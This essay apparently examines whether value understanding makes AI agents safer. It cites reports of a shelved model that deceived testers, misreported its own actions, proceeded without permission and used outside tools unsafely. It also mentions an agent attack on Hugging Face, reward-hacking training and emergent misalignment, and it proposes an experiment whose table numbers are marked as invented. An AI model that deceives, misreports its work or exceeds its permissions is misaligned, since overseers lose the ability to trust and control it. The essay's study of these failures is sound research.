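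In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to make an agent keep working when it meets obstacles and also stay within its permitted limits.

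An AI assistant that never stops when it meets a difficulty will eventually sign a contract it has no authority to sign, but stopping at every difficulty would make it useless.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a similar result from an earlier comparison. In simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. But newer models also differ from older ones in their training, so greater capability may not be the cause, and OpenAI was still planning to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse. OpenAI had scheduled that model's launch before the test results came in, so it presumably expected the model to pass, but the tests found a problem.

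### Bad goals and artificial tests

Someone who thinks AI is safer when it understands values can reply that poor understanding was not clearly to blame in any of these cases, and that the training goals may have been at fault. Evans's own explanation of emergent misalignment supports this. A malicious assistant is more likely than a good one to hand over insecure code without comment, so every example nudges the model towards being malicious, and nothing in the training counteracts this.

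Something similar may have happened before the Hugging Face attack, if earlier training rewarded agents for high scores however they got them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. If investigators find runs that did, the remedy may be to reward different behaviour, without changing how capable the AI is.

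The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that understanding is enough. MIRI's side has warned about an AI that knows what people want and pursues a badly chosen goal anyway. The difficulty Jain describes also suggests that companies don't yet know how to choose goals that avoid the problem. GPT-4o's good behaviour before the fine-tuning is still consistent with Barnett's view that good behaviour generalises.

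Test conditions excuse some of the failures more than others. Agents in a hacking test may treat everything they meet as part of the exercise, and GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved in tests designed to find misbehaviour, but Hugging Face was a real company outside the exercise. Nobody can work out a failure rate from these cases, because news reports cover the incidents and leave out the ordinary jobs in which an agent did what it was told.

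Value understanding may still be necessary despite these results. A driver who doesn't know the speed limit can keep to it only by luck, even though drivers who do know it often break it. To find out how much understanding contributes, researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 can't isolate its effect because the two models differ in too many ways.

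### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could start with many copies of one model. Half would get extra training in predicting what people would object to, and the other half would get the same amount of unrelated training. Within each half, they would reward some copies only for finishing tasks, and others for finishing them without exceeding their permissions. They would then check that the prediction training had improved the copies' understanding of human values and left skills such as coding and planning unchanged.

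Each copy would then run simulated businesses. People who didn't know how each copy had been trained would count its unauthorised acts from complete logs, since they couldn't rely on the copies' own reports, given what happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. The table uses invented numbers to show how many unauthorised acts per 1,000 jobs one might expect under each of three views.

| View | Reward for finishing: ordinary understanding | Reward for finishing: better understanding | Reward for staying within permission: ordinary understanding | Reward for staying within permission: better understanding |
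|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding makes an AI safer whatever its goal | 100 | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| Understanding helps only an AI that has learned to respect limits | 100 | 100 | 40 | 8 |
| Understanding mainly helps an AI get round limits | 100 | 150 | 40 | 60 |

With 1,000 jobs in each group, the difference between 40 and 8 would be nearly five standard errors. The jobs should be spread over several separately trained copies, because a single copy might turn out unusually good or bad by chance.

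The hardest part would be changing only the model's understanding. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can alter a model's character, so training a model to understand what people object to might also make it care more about their objections. The researchers could avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and, in half of the jobs, attaching an accurate note on what the owner would mind, such as losing the fire insurance. If the assistant cancelled the policy anyway, it couldn't be because it didn't know the owner would mind. But an assistant that kept the policy might only have been treating the note as an order, so this easier version would be a better test of whether understanding is enough than of how much it helps.

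Before anyone runs either version, people on each side of the argument could give a probability for each row of the table. These would be forecasts about value understanding itself, and anyone could score them within months.
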